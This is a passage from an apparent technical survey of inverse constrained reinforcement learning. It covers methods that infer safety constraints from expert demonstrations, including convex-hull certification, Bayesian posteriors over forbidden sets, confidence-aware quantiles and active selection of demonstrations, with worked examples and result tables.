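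The multi-task experiment put the Ant in a maze of 10×10 cells, 36 of which were walls. The robot could walk through walls, but each step inside one incurred a cost of 1. There were ten tasks, one for each cell in the right-hand column.

| Training data | Wall cells found | Open cells wrongly marked as walls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One task | 36 of 36 | 15 of 64 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, then averaged | 36 of 36 | 16 of 64 |
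| Ten tasks learned together | 36 of 36 | 0 of 64 |

The false walls in the first row cover seven of the ten goals. Averaging doesn't remove such errors, because most of the ten separate networks are trained without any demonstrations that use a given corridor, while the combined network's training data includes some. The robot's policies relied on a route planner working on the same grid, so this test was easier than controlling all of a robot's joints through a maze.

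### Certifying behaviour without knowing the rewards

Lindner and colleagues drop the requirement that the learner knows the rewards. Each policy $\pi$ has average features $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$, which are discounted totals of measured quantities such as speed or time spent close to other cars. They assume that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, so a constraint has the form $\phi\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi)\le\xi$ with unknown weights $\phi$ and budget $\xi$. If two policies satisfy this inequality, so does any policy whose features are a weighted average of theirs. The learner can therefore certify every policy in

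$$\mathcal{S}=\Big\{\pi:\ \mathbf{f}(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_i),\;\; w_i\ge0,\;\;\sum_i w_i=1\Big\},$$

where $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ are the demonstrated policies. The features of these policies form the convex hull of the demonstrated features, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

Suppose two safe experts have average features (1, 3) and (3, 1). A policy at (2, 2), halfway between them, is safe whatever the constraint is. A policy at (3, 3) would be safe if the rule is that neither feature may exceed 3, but unsafe if the rule is that their sum may not exceed 4. Both experts obey both rules, so the demonstrations don't determine which rule applies, and the learner leaves (3, 3) out. It also leaves out (1, 1), because a feature might measure something that must stay high enough, such as distance from the car in front. A designer who knows that lowering either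 feature never increases the danger could certify (1, 1) as well.

The safety guarantee doesn't require the experts to be optimal. It does require the following:

- Every demonstrated policy is safe on average. One unsafe expert at (4, 4) would extend the hull to include (3, 3).
- The chosen features capture everything the constraint depends on.
- The learner knows the average features exactly. With estimates from recorded trajectories, a certified policy may slightly exceed the budget, and halving the permitted excess takes about four times as many trajectories.

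The certificate still holds when the dynamics change, because the inequality depends only on the features a policy produces. An agent that copies an expert's actions has no such guarantee, since the same actions may lead to different features under the new dynamics. This explains why copying became unsafe in the earlier grid results when the dynamics changed, while the learned constraint remained safe.

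A good policy must earn high reward as well as be safe. If every demonstration is optimal for some linear reward, and future rewards come from the same distribution, then with enough demonstrations the agent loses no reward by staying within the hull. An optimal policy for a linear reward lies at a corner of the true safe region, so the demonstrations have to reveal the corners that are optimal for these rewards. For a region with 20 corners, the bound requires about 1,060 demonstrations for 90% confidence. The driving simulation needed far fewer, and whenever the optimiser found a policy inside the hull, it was safe.

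Kim and colleagues object that the method makes the learner repeat what experts already did, so it may do very badly on a new task. This is a serious problem for linear rewards, because they are always maximized at a corner of the hull, and each corner is a demonstration. In the example, if the reward were the sum of the two features, the agent could never score more than 4, although (3, 3) would score 6. Lindner and colleagues prove that the method can't be made less cautious without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the hull, some constraint that fits all the demonstrations forbids that policy.

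The agent can do more than replay the demonstrations when the features leave out some details of behaviour. In the driving test, cars learned from left and right turns and then drove straight on. A hull built on features that included the direction of travel would have ruled that out. The designer's choice of features therefore determines how far the agent may depart from the demonstrations, and any feature left out to allow more freedom must be irrelevant to safety.

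The two methods also make opposite mistakes when demonstrations are scarce. Kim and colleagues' learner is given the rewards, so it can treat an expert's failure to choose (3, 3) as evidence that it is banned, but it may permit something dangerous that no expert had a reason to try. Lindner and colleagues' learner forbids anything it can't certify as safe, so it may rule out safe options.

### Separating the task from the constraint

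A hull can be used to classify behaviour as permitted or forbidden, but not to work out what the experts wanted. Recovering both the reward and the constraint is harder, since experts may avoid a behaviour either because its reward is low or because a constraint forbids it. Telling these apart requires an extra assumption.

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, let the designer draw the line by choosing the features that belong to the task. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning first fits an overall reward $r$, which includes the expert's caution. The method then splits it into a task reward and a remainder, $r=r_p+r_c$, by solving

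$$\min_{r_p\in\mathcal{R}_p}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_p(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{R}_p$ is the set of allowed task rewards, $\pi_p$ is the policy that pursues only $r_p$, and $\pi$ is the policy for the whole reward. The task reward explains as much of the behaviour as it can, and the remainder becomes the cost, $c=-r_c$.

Suppose a waiter robot's overall reward is 10 for reaching a table, minus 4 for every step on which its tray tilts by more than 15 degrees. If the allowed task features describe only the tray's position and the goal, the 10 is assigned to the task and the tilt penalty becomes the constraint. If the designer also lists tilt as a task feature, the penalty can be absorbed into the task reward, leaving no constraint. The opposite mistake is to omit a feature that reflects only the demonstrator's preference. If the demonstrator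 moves slowly out of habit and speed isn't a task feature, slow movement becomes part of the constraint.

To reuse the constraint, Jang and colleagues set the cost limit to the highest cost of any demonstrated step, so that every demonstration remains permissible. This also deals with a remaining ambiguity, which is that adding a constant to the task reward does not change behaviour in a task of fixed length but raises the cost of every step by the same amount. Because the limit rises equally, the same steps stay permitted. The drawback, as with McPherson and colleagues' risk threshold, is that one careless step permanently loosens the limit.

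Jang and colleagues tested the method on simulated tray-carrying, wall-following and wiping. The tray task had 32 demonstrations of 100 steps each, all with a bar-shaped object. The 6,000 test cases used three types of object, and half had random start and goal positions. In new scenarios, the method's success rate was up to 72% higher than that of the next best of five alternatives. They also ran the tray and wall tasks on a real robot arm. The goal and the rule are easy to tell apart in these tasks, so separating them by hand should work best here.

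*Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) uses two nested levels of optimisation. The outer level adjusts the weights in a cost function to make the demonstrations as likely as possible. For each setting of those weights, the inner level finds a reward and a policy that match the experts' average reward features and average cost. *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (Liu and Zhu, 2023) instead learns the reward, which can be a neural network, in the outer level and the cost in the inner level.

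In each version, the function learned at the inner level must be a weighted sum of chosen features. This makes the inner problem strictly convex, so it has exactly one solution for any given outer function, but more than one pair of reward and cost can still fit the demonstrations. Suppose a total weight of −2 per step on grass reproduces the experts' behaviour, and both the reward and the cost can depend on grass. For a reward weight of 0, the inner level returns a cost of 2, and for a reward weight of −1.5, it returns a cost of 0.5. All such pairs predict the same behaviour, so the outer level cannot distinguish them. In their survey, Liu and colleagues likewise point out that infinitely many combinations of reward and constraint still explain the demonstrations.

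Using separate features for the reward and the cost removes this particular ambiguity. For example, the reward could depend only on distance to the goal and the cost only on obstacles. The designer then separates reward from cost in much the same way as in Jang and colleagues' method.

### Experts who react to one another

Liu and Zhu's experts also share a space, so a learner can misread one expert's detour if it ignores the others. Suppose two robots need the same doorway and one waits for the other. Waiting reduces the robot's reward, so a learner that observes only that robot may infer that the doorway is forbidden. If the learner tracks both positions, it can detect that the robot stops only when the doorway is occupied, and infer that the constraint is on both robots being there at the same time.

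Tracking all the experts at once takes a lot of computation. In the 2022 experiment, three experts cross a 9×9 grid while avoiding obstacles and each other. Each expert has nine possible actions, and moves fail 20% of the time. One expert has 729 state-action pairs, but three together have $729^3$, about 387 million. Four learners saw 10, 20, 30 and 40 demonstrations respectively, and exchanged their estimates but not the demonstrations. The comparison methods had all 100 demonstrations and the true reward.

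| Method | Knows the true reward | Learned constraints that were false | True constraints missed | Total reward (experts: 2,003) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and Zhu, four learners | no | 0% | 18% | 1,873 to 1,891 |
| Greedy search, ordinary entropy | yes | 18% | 24% | 1,162 |
| Greedy search, causal entropy | yes | 9% | 12% | 1,777 |

Good behaviour didn't depend on recovering the reward accurately. The distance between the learned and true reward weights was about 75% of the length of the true weight vector. Some of this error may be harmless, since weights in the right proportions but a quarter of the right size would give the same figure. Still, anyone reusing the learned reward would need to check it separately. The missed constraints were bans on actions that the experts would rarely have taken anyway.

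The 2023 version learns from demonstrations as they arrive. It updates the reward and cost once per round instead of fully solving the inner problem, which made each round about 7.5 times as fast as with the nested method. In one test, the experts are two patrollers swapping positions, and the learners are evaders who want to reach a goal without being caught. After 40 demonstrations, about 5% of the learned constraints were false and 1% of the true ones were missing. Policies trained on the result imitated the patrollers successfully about 96% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the nested method. Liu and Zhu point out that poachers could use such a system to evade rangers, and suggest that patrols should regularly behave in misleading ways. This would violate the assumption that demonstrators' behaviour reflects their real goals and limits.

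Both versions assume that the experts cooperate to maximise the sum of their rewards. Competition would make a detour harder to interpret. A driver may give way to an aggressive driver because they correctly believe the other car won't stop, rather than because a rule forbids going first. To rule out that explanation, the learner would need to model how each driver expects the others to respond.

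### A mixture of experts

Demonstrations can also come from experts who act separately and obey different constraints, a case that Qiao, Liu and colleagues consider in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (2023). Trucks, for instance, must keep a longer distance than cars, but recorded trajectories may not be labeled by vehicle type. A single constraint learned from all of them could be too strict for cars or too lax for trucks.

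Their method repeats three steps. It sorts the trajectories by type, learns a feasibility function for each type in much the same way as Anwar and colleagues, and trains a policy for each type under its own constraint. For the sorting, a neural network estimates how often each type $z$ visits each state and action, $p(s,a|z)$. With every type equally likely beforehand, the probability that a trajectory $\tau$ belongs to type $z$ is

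$$p(z|\tau)=\frac{\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}p(s,a|z)}{\sum_{z'}\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}p(s,a|z')} .$$

Using whole trajectories matters because trucks and cars behave alike most of the time. If each step is only 1.1 times as likely for a truck as for a car, one step gives a 52% probability of a truck, but 50 such steps give 99%. The formula treats the steps as independent evidence, which they aren't, so the method will tend to be overconfident.

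The method then assigns each trajectory entirely to its most likely type. A wrong assignment can be dangerous, because if a car that follows closely is grouped with the trucks, its trajectory counts as evidence that trucks may follow closely too. To keep the types distinct, training gives each type's policy a bonus for resembling the most typical states and actions of its own type and not those of the others.

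Qiao and colleagues report that their method recovers constraints and controls agents better than the baselines on grids and simulated robots. In some of the robot tests, one type of expert had to stay left of a line and the other right of it. Because these types never occupy the same positions, they are much easier to tell apart than cars and trucks on the same road.

Shah and colleagues start from the opposite assumption: the experts share their constraints and differ in their preferences. Their method also has to sort unlabelled trajectories, but it allows partial membership. If $\rho_k$ is the estimated share of experts of type $k$, $w_k$ their preference weights and $C$ the shared forbidden set, trajectory $\tau_i$ belongs to type $k$ with probability

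$$q_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\,P(\tau_i\mid C,w_k)}{\sum_j \rho_j\,P(\tau_i\mid C,w_j)} .$$

The method calculates these probabilities, uses them to update the shares and preferences, and then runs the greedy search for forbidden cells that no expert visited. It repeats these steps with the enlarged forbidden set.

The main example is a 6×6 grid with grass, rocks, water and ordinary ground. One expert prefers grass and the other rocks, and neither may enter water. The learner received 20 unlabelled trajectories, ten from each expert. It found the water cells and the main preferences, but it also forbade several ordinary cells that neither expert had visited. Adding a second expert covers more of the grid, but much of it remains unexplored because both experts travel from the same start to the same goal.

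The method learned a dislike of water as well as a ban on entering it. Once water is forbidden, neither the demonstrations nor the model's trajectories enter it, so they can't show whether the experts would like it. The negative weight must have been learned before the search added the ban. This can interfere with finding constraints, because the more an early dislike accounts for the experts avoiding water, the less a ban improves the fit, and the search may stop before adding it.

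It is unclear how much the separate preferences help. Shah and colleagues reran the method with only one preference type, using 50 random sets of demonstrations. The F1 score, which combines the share of inferred constraints that are real with the share of real ones found, was 0.891 with one type and 0.907 with two. This difference is small compared with the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.155 and 0.129. Each trajectory was about 3% more likely with two types. Since the search may forbid only unvisited cells with either one type or two, most of the method's accuracy probably comes from pooling the routes.

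The same caution applies to the comparison with other methods on a 5×5 grid. Shah and colleagues report a constraint error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for that of Anwar and colleagues. But the version with a single preference type also had an error of about 0.027 in the separate test. The advantage may therefore come simply from learning a reward, which the other methods are given in advance.

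The methods of Qiao et al. and Shah et al. could explain the same data differently. If half the drivers avoid a toll road, the first method can attribute this to a ban on those drivers, and the second to a dislike of paying. Both methods require the designer to choose the number of types, and neither tests whether the drivers differ in their rules or their tastes. As in the earlier toll example, distinguishing these explanations requires demonstrations in which drivers give up a lot by avoiding the road.

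## Measuring uncertainty and deciding when to collect more demonstrations

Nearly all the methods so far return a single constraint, with no measure of how much to trust it. A designer needs that measure before deploying an agent or asking the expert for more demonstrations.

Nobody can predict whether the agent will slip on its next crossing of the icy route, and watching more crossings won't change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. The learner may also be unsure whether the ice is forbidden. That question has a definite answer, and the learner is unsure only because it has seen too little. This uncertainty is epistemic, and the right demonstrations can reduce it.

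A single best estimate does not show epistemic uncertainty. A learner might give two actions the same feasibility rating of 0.9, one based on 8 observations and the other on 98. A Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1, distinguishes the two cases. For each action, the learner starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rating as equally likely. It then adds 1 to the first parameter for each observation that the action is permitted and 1 to the second for each observation that it is not.

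| Observations for, against | Distribution | Mean | 30% quantile | 5% quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 0 | Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 89, 9 | Beta(90, 10) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The true rating has a 95% chance of being above the 5% quantile, so a cautious designer can assume a rating of at least 0.85 for the second action but only 0.72 for the first.

### A probability for every forbidden set

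Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single estimate. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(C\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;P(\mathcal D\mid C)\,P(C).$$

The prior $P(C)$ measures how plausible the forbidden set $C$ was before any demonstrations, and the likelihood $P(\mathcal D\mid C)$ measures how well $C$ explains the demonstrations. The posterior $P(C\mid\mathcal D)$ is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

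In the earlier example, a 4-step shortcut runs through cells A and B, and the expert takes an 8-step detour. Suppose those are the only two routes, $\beta=1$, and A and B each have an independent 20% prior chance of being forbidden.

| Forbidden | Prior | After 1 detour | After 10 detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| A only | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| B only | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
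| both | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The probability that A is forbidden rises from 0.20 to 0.54 after one detour, but only to 0.56 after ten. If each cell has a prior probability $q$ of being forbidden, further detours can raise this probability only to $1/(2-q)$.

A map of separate probabilities for each cell can mislead. In the posterior after ten detours, the shortcut is almost certainly forbidden, but neither of its cells is more than 56% likely to be forbidden. An agent that avoided only cells more than 60% likely to be forbidden would take the shortcut. It should instead add up the probabilities of all the forbidden sets that its whole route would violate.

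A 10×10 grid has $2^{100}$ possible forbidden sets, too many to list, so the learner has to sample them. A standard sampler starts with any set and proposes changing one cell at a time. It always accepts a change that makes the set more probable, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. After one detour, a sampler at "A only" would accept a move to "both" 25% of the time and a move to "neither" 7% of the time. In the long run, the share of samples that include a cell estimates the probability that the cell is forbidden.

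Papadimitriou and colleagues report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods. Their method can learn from fragments of trajectories, even isolated state-action pairs, and from imperfect experts. One way to allow for mistakes in the likelihood is to give forbidden states a large penalty instead of making them impossible. Suppose the expert crosses the lion's bridge once in 20 trips. A strict ban would make this record impossible, but under a penalty of 6 it is more than $10^{15}$ times as likely as with no constraint.

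Sampling is slow because calculating the likelihood for each proposed constraint set requires a new policy. Papadimitriou and colleagues also offer a hierarchical version that infers constraints in separate parts of the environment and then combines them. Splitting a 10×10 grid into four 5×5 blocks reduces the number of possible sets from about $10^{30}$ to about 134 million. A detour that crosses several blocks may be harder to interpret, since no single block contains all the evidence.

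In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) infer constraints from preferences, which avoids recomputing the policy. A person sorts demonstrations into ranked groups, and the sampler searches for penalties under which the better groups score higher. This only requires scoring the trajectories already collected. According to Papadimitriou's thesis, *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, the method can also distinguish mild violations from severe ones. The disadvantage is that someone has to supply and rank worse demonstrations as well as good ones.

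### A distribution for each action

The Bayesian method of 2022 needs a finite list of states and actions. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to continuous spaces with a neural network that outputs two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, for each state and action. The feasibility rating $\phi$ follows Beta($a$, $b$), and the cost is $1-\phi$. Calculating the exact posterior is impractical, so they fit an approximation $q$ by maximising

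$$\mathbb E_q\big[\log P(\mathcal D\mid\phi)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\phi\mid\mathcal D)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big).$$

The first term favours ratings that make the demonstrations likely, and the second penalises moving away from the prior $p$. With a uniform prior, the penalty is 1.3 for Beta(9, 1) and 2.1 for Beta(90, 10), so the network should output the narrower distribution only if doing so improves the first term by more than 0.8. This approach is called variational inference.

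However, the method approximates the penalty by summing it over the state-action pairs in the data. If repeat visits each count, as they do in ordinary minibatch training, duplicating every demonstration doubles both terms and leaves the best $a$ and $b$ unchanged. The width of the distribution then no longer measures the amount of evidence, although it did in the first table.

The agents nevertheless behaved better than those trained with MECL, the single-estimate method described earlier. These results come from 100 test runs per task on a benchmark published in the same paper.

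| Task | Variational: violation rate, feasible reward | MECL: violation rate, feasible reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half Cheetah | 0%, 3,810 | 40%, 3,020 |
| Ant | 2%, 13,700 | 0%, 8,550 |
| Pendulum | 39%, 6.64 | 73%, 1.02 |
| Walker | 7%, 93 | 19%, 127 |
| Swimmer | 59%, 191 | 88%, 64 |
| Driving, speed limit | 24%, −0.90 | 31%, 0.97 |
| Driving, distance limit | 31%, 4.60 | 41%, 2.15 |

The variational method had significantly fewer violations on five of the seven tasks and significantly higher rewards on five. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training the agent against constraints sampled from the distribution, which makes it more cautious. But caution can reduce violations even if the probabilities are wrong, so these results don't show that the distributions have the right width. When the demonstrations contained violations, MECL was the most robust of the four methods tested.

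### A constraint at a chosen confidence

Earlier Bayesian methods usually reduce the distribution to its mean before training the agent, which discards the information about confidence. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose a confidence level $\lambda$. Their method aims to return the loosest constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. It replaces the mean rating with a quantile:

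$$\phi^*(\tau)=\text{the }(1-\lambda)\text{ quantile of }\mathrm{Beta}\big(a(\tau),b(\tau)\big),\qquad P\big(\phi(\tau)\ge\phi^*(\tau)\big)\ge\lambda .$$

At 95% confidence, the two actions in the first table would get ratings of 0.72 and 0.85. At 70%, the level used in most of the experiments, they would get 0.87 and 0.89, so the amount of data affects the ratings much less.

The method rates whole trajectories. A neural network compares a trajectory with each demonstration, and each comparison contributes between 0 and 1 to the evidence for and against it. If the method adds these contributions to Beta(1, 1), the most favourable result possible with eight demonstrations is Beta(9, 1). Rating a trajectory at 0.95 with 95% confidence would take at least 58 demonstrations. This limit matters because the network's training has no prior to discourage overconfidence. Training maximises the likelihood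 of the demonstrations with $\phi^*$ in place of $\phi$, which rewards high quantiles for the expert's trajectories.

The guarantee should ensure that the learned minimum distance between cars is at least as large as the true minimum safe distance. The paper's driving illustration reverses this by stating that the true minimum should be at least as large as the learned one, which would allow cars to drive too close together.

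#### Did the confidence hold?

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots with random disturbances and two motorway tasks, repeating each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, they expected a violation rate below 30%. Training brought the rate below 30% on every robot except the pendulum, where the highest rewards lie next to the forbidden region and every method performed poorly. On Walker, they also tried confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% with 150 demonstrations. Higher confidence led to fewer violations but lower rewards, and the violation rate stayed within the expected limit at every level.

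This is only indirect evidence, because the confidence level describes the constraint, while the violation rate describes the agent's behaviour. Suppose 30% of the learned constraints are too loose. The violation rate could be close to zero if the gaps lie in places the agent rarely visits, but if they lie on the best route, an agent with one of those constraints could violate the true constraint on every trip. A more direct test would draw many independent sets of demonstrations, learn a constraint from each, and count how many of the constraints permit something forbidden.

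They also measured calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match how often the predictions are correct. On 500 trajectories, half of them feasible, their method had a smaller calibration error than the variational method on four of the five robots and a similar error on the pendulum. These results are better evidence for the ratings, but they don't test whether the constraint as a whole has the promised confidence. As they acknowledge, the method doesn't guarantee that the policy will obey the true constraint.

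The comparisons are slow because every trajectory from the policy has to be compared with every demonstration. The robot experiments took about 80 hours on two A100 GPUs.

#### When to stop collecting

The same method gives a rule for deciding whether there are enough demonstrations. The user sets the confidence level and a minimum reward, then trains a policy under the learned constraint. With few demonstrations, the constraint has to be strict to reach the required confidence, so the policy earns little reward. More demonstrations allow a looser constraint at the same confidence. If the policy falls short of the minimum reward, the user can keep collecting demonstrations until it reaches the minimum, or accept a lower confidence level.

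On Walker, at 80% confidence, rewards rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 200 to 300, and violations eventually fell below 20% in all three cases. In another test, Subramanian and colleagues raised the required reward from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200 and found that reaching higher targets took more demonstrations.

The rule doesn't show why the reward is low. If the true constraint makes the target impossible, or if the policy is badly trained, the user could keep collecting demonstrations indefinitely. In the A-or-B example, more demonstrations of the same detour would never justify permitting a route through A at high confidence. If the reward stops rising before it reaches the target, the user should change the task being demonstrated or check the policy training before collecting more demonstrations of the same task.

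### Handling chance and missing data together

*Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) addresses both kinds of uncertainty. To account for chance, the method predicts the distribution of future costs and limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst outcomes. Policy B from the earlier table, which has a cost of 50 on one trip in 20, averages 4.4 overall but 11.6 over the worst 25% of trips. A limit on CVaR can therefore rule out a policy whose average cost looks acceptable.

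The setting makes a large difference. Xu and Liu used the worst 25% of outcomes for Half Cheetah and the pendulum, but the worst 95% for Ant, Walker and Swimmer. By their definition, the 95% setting averages over nearly all outcomes and would give policy B a value of 4.5, so the constraint on those three robots was hardly more risk-averse than an ordinary average.

For missing data, they measure how much different versions of the constraint network disagree. They create the versions by randomly switching off parts of the network, a technique called dropout. For a trajectory $\bar\tau$ unlike the training data, the measure is

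$$I=H\big[p(\Phi\mid\bar\tau,\mathcal D)\big]-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\big[p(\Phi\mid\bar\tau;\omega_m)\big],$$

where $\Phi$ says whether the trajectory is feasible, $\omega_m$ is one of $M$ versions, and $H$ is entropy. If two versions give feasibilities of 0.99 and 0.01, each is confident but they contradict each other, and $I$ is 0.64. If both give 0.5, $I$ is zero. They agree that the trajectory could go either way, so the measure attributes none of the uncertainty to missing data.

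Xu and Liu generate extra trajectories to reduce the disagreement. They train one generator on the expert's trajectories and another on the current policy's. Each generator works like a network of pipes in which the flow into every state must equal the flow out. Flow ends at the final states of the recorded trajectories. The generator chooses each action with probability proportional to the flow through it, which produces new trajectories that end in those same states. The learner then treats trajectories from the expert's generator as feasible and those from the policy's generator as infeasible.

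The generated routes contain no new information from the expert. The published reward for the expert's generator depends only on where a trajectory ends, so it wouldn't penalise a route over the lion's bridge. If the generator produced such a route, the learner would treat it as evidence that the bridge is safe. The versions of the network might then agree more, even though the expert's behaviour rules out no additional constraints. In the grid that Xu and Liu illustrate, the extra routes helped by removing false prohibitions, but a designer should check generated routes before trusting them.

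With noisy movement and four random seeds, the results on the robots were:

| Robot | Xu and Liu: reward, violation rate | Variational: reward, violation rate | Anwar and colleagues: reward, violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half Cheetah | 1,714, 7% | 615, 57% | 343, 67% |
| Ant | 1,314, 42% | 642, 37% | 965, 52% |
| Walker | 400, 0% | 92, 0% | 167, 0% |
| Swimmer | 177, 86% | 106, 88% | 91, 90% |
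| Pendulum | 0.26, 52% | 0.14, 91% | 0.14, 93% |

The new method earned the most reward on every robot, but it clearly reduced violations on only two. Versions without the risk limit or without the generated trajectories still generally beat the earlier methods, so each part seems to help on its own.

On three 7×7 grids where 1% of moves were random, the new method had violation rates of 13%, 9% and 34%, compared with 35%, 33% and 45% for the variational method. When only 0.1% of moves were random, the new method's rate on the third grid was still 38%. A ten-step trip at that noise level would include a random move only about 1% of the time, so most of those violations must have come from errors in the constraint or the policy.

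### Choosing the next demonstration

The learner can find out what the expert would do by making a well-chosen request, but not by generating trajectories. In the A-or-B example after ten detours, suppose the learner asks for a task whose best route passes through A but not B. The probability that the expert would use that route is about 44%. The answer would therefore provide about 0.99 bits of information, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no question, whereas an eleventh detour would provide almost none.

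Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose such tasks in continuous spaces. They describe the constraint with a function $g$, which is positive in forbidden places and zero at the boundary. A Gaussian process represents the learner's uncertainty about $g$. It gives a best estimate and a variance at every point, and can also generate sample functions that fit the data. The method repeats these steps:

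1. Use the optimality conditions to find where the demonstrations touch the boundary and which way it faces there.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to these points and directions, then draw several possible boundaries from it.
3. On each possible boundary, find the point with the highest variance.
4. Choose a start and a goal for which the shortest permitted path should press against the boundary at that point.
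5. Ask for the demonstrations and add them to the data.

For a bulging obstacle, step 4 draws a line just inside the suspected boundary and places the start and goal where the line emerges on either side. The direct path is blocked, so the expert has to go around the bulge and touch it. That doesn't work where the boundary curves inward, so the method also tries a line at right angles to the boundary. It requests demonstrations for both lines because the local shape is unknown.

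Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. Accuracy is the share of test points that each method correctly classified as permitted or forbidden.

| System and obstacle | Active choice | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wheeled robot, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
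| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |

The differences look small because most test points are far from any boundary and easy to classify. For the third obstacle, the active method reduced the error rate from 5.08% to 0.44%. Most of the random method's extra mistakes were near the boundaries, where an agent taking a short route is most likely to go. The active method also did better on a real seven-joint robot arm, but Qiu and colleagues judged that test from pictures of the recovered obstacle and did not measure accuracy.

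These experiments favour the method in one respect, because the simulated demonstrators satisfied the optimality conditions it relies on. A person who leaves extra room around an obstacle would lead the method to overestimate the obstacle's size. Unlike the exploration strategies of Yue and colleagues, the method has no bound on how many samples it needs.

Anyone using it should check the proposed starts and goals before sending a person or robot there. The published safety test is missing a minus sign, so as written it favours points that are probably forbidden. Even with the sign corrected, the settings require most of these points to have only a 55% chance of being safe, and some only 30%. Thresholds this low make it easier to place points close to the boundary, where they are informative, but are too low for a physical hazard.

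The designer should request another demonstration only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose a route through A would save 4 steps per trip on a new task, but entering A is as bad as taking 100 extra steps if A is forbidden. If the probability that A is forbidden is 56%, the agent should avoid it. There is a 44% chance that a demonstration would show A to be permitted, so requesting one would save about 1.8 steps per trip on average. Over 1,000 trips, the designer should request the demonstration if providing it is less of a burden than about 1,800 extra steps. If the agent will make the trip only once, it should go around A without a further demonstration.

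## Learning without trying unsafe actions

Asking a competent expert for another demonstration carries little risk, but letting the learner act can be dangerous, and most of the methods so far do this in every round of training. The first policy is trained without a constraint, so the agent goes wherever the reward is highest, which is often the forbidden option. In the lion example, the agent crosses the lower bridge in round 1. Later policies are only as safe as the partly learned constraint. An agent that trained for 5 million steps and broke the rule on 1% of them would break it 50,000 times.

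In a simulator, these violations do no harm. The simulator has to get the reward and the movement right, but it doesn't need to contain the lion. Anwar and colleagues note that even this kind of simulator is difficult to build for some systems, such as plant controllers, and they suggest learning from logs alone. If the simulator is inaccurate, the learner may misread the expert's detours, as in the ice example, and the agent may then break the real constraint after deployment.

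A learner can avoid trying unsafe actions by working out what else the expert could have done, or by using records of what others have already done.

### Sampling trajectories that would beat the expert

Chou and colleagues infer that any trajectory that would have beaten an optimal expert must break an unknown rule. To find such trajectories, they use an algorithm called hit-and-run sampling, which treats a whole trajectory as one point in a space with many dimensions. For example, ten steps with two position coordinates and two controls each make a point in 40 dimensions. The trajectories that cost less than the demonstration, obey the known rules of motion and reach the goal form a region in this space. The sampler explores it as follows:

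1. Start from a trajectory inside the region.
2. Choose a random direction.
3. Find how far the line in that direction stays inside the region.
4. Move to a random point on that part of the line, record the trajectory there, and return to step 2.

In the long run, the samples cover the region evenly. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, step 3 only requires solving a quadratic equation. In harder cases, the sampler tries points on the line and shortens the interval after each miss, which takes longer.

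The learner then labels each grid cell $z$ with $O(z)=1$ if it is forbidden and 0 if it isn't. An integer program finds labels that satisfy

$$\sum_{z\in\text{demonstration}}O(z)=0,\qquad \sum_{z\in\text{better trajectory}}O(z)\ge 1 .$$

A long unsafe trajectory provides little information, because any of its cells could be the forbidden one. If it crosses ten cells of unknown status, it rules out only one in 1,024 of the possible sets of forbidden cells. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample short, lower-cost replacements for parts of a demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If a replacement adds only one new cell, that cell must be forbidden, which rules out half of the sets. This works when costs add up along the trajectory, so that a lower-cost part lowers the total.

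The solver can still attribute a violation to the wrong cell. In a test with a simulated car, some sampled paths took an inefficient detour through an area that no demonstration covered, and made up for it by cutting through the obstacle. The solver marked some cells in the harmless area as forbidden.

Chou and colleagues also tested the method on imperfect human driving in a simulator. They treated any path with a cost below 90% of the demonstration's as certainly unsafe, and reduced the probability steadily to zero as the cost rose to 100%. For example, they gave a path at 95% of the demonstration's cost a 50% chance of being unsafe. The solver then gave each cell a probability instead of a yes-or-no label. As they expected, the error was higher than in any of their other experiments, because some paths had the wrong labels.

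The 2018 method requires equations for how the system moves. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* can use a simulator instead.

### Inferring a limit from the slope of the reward

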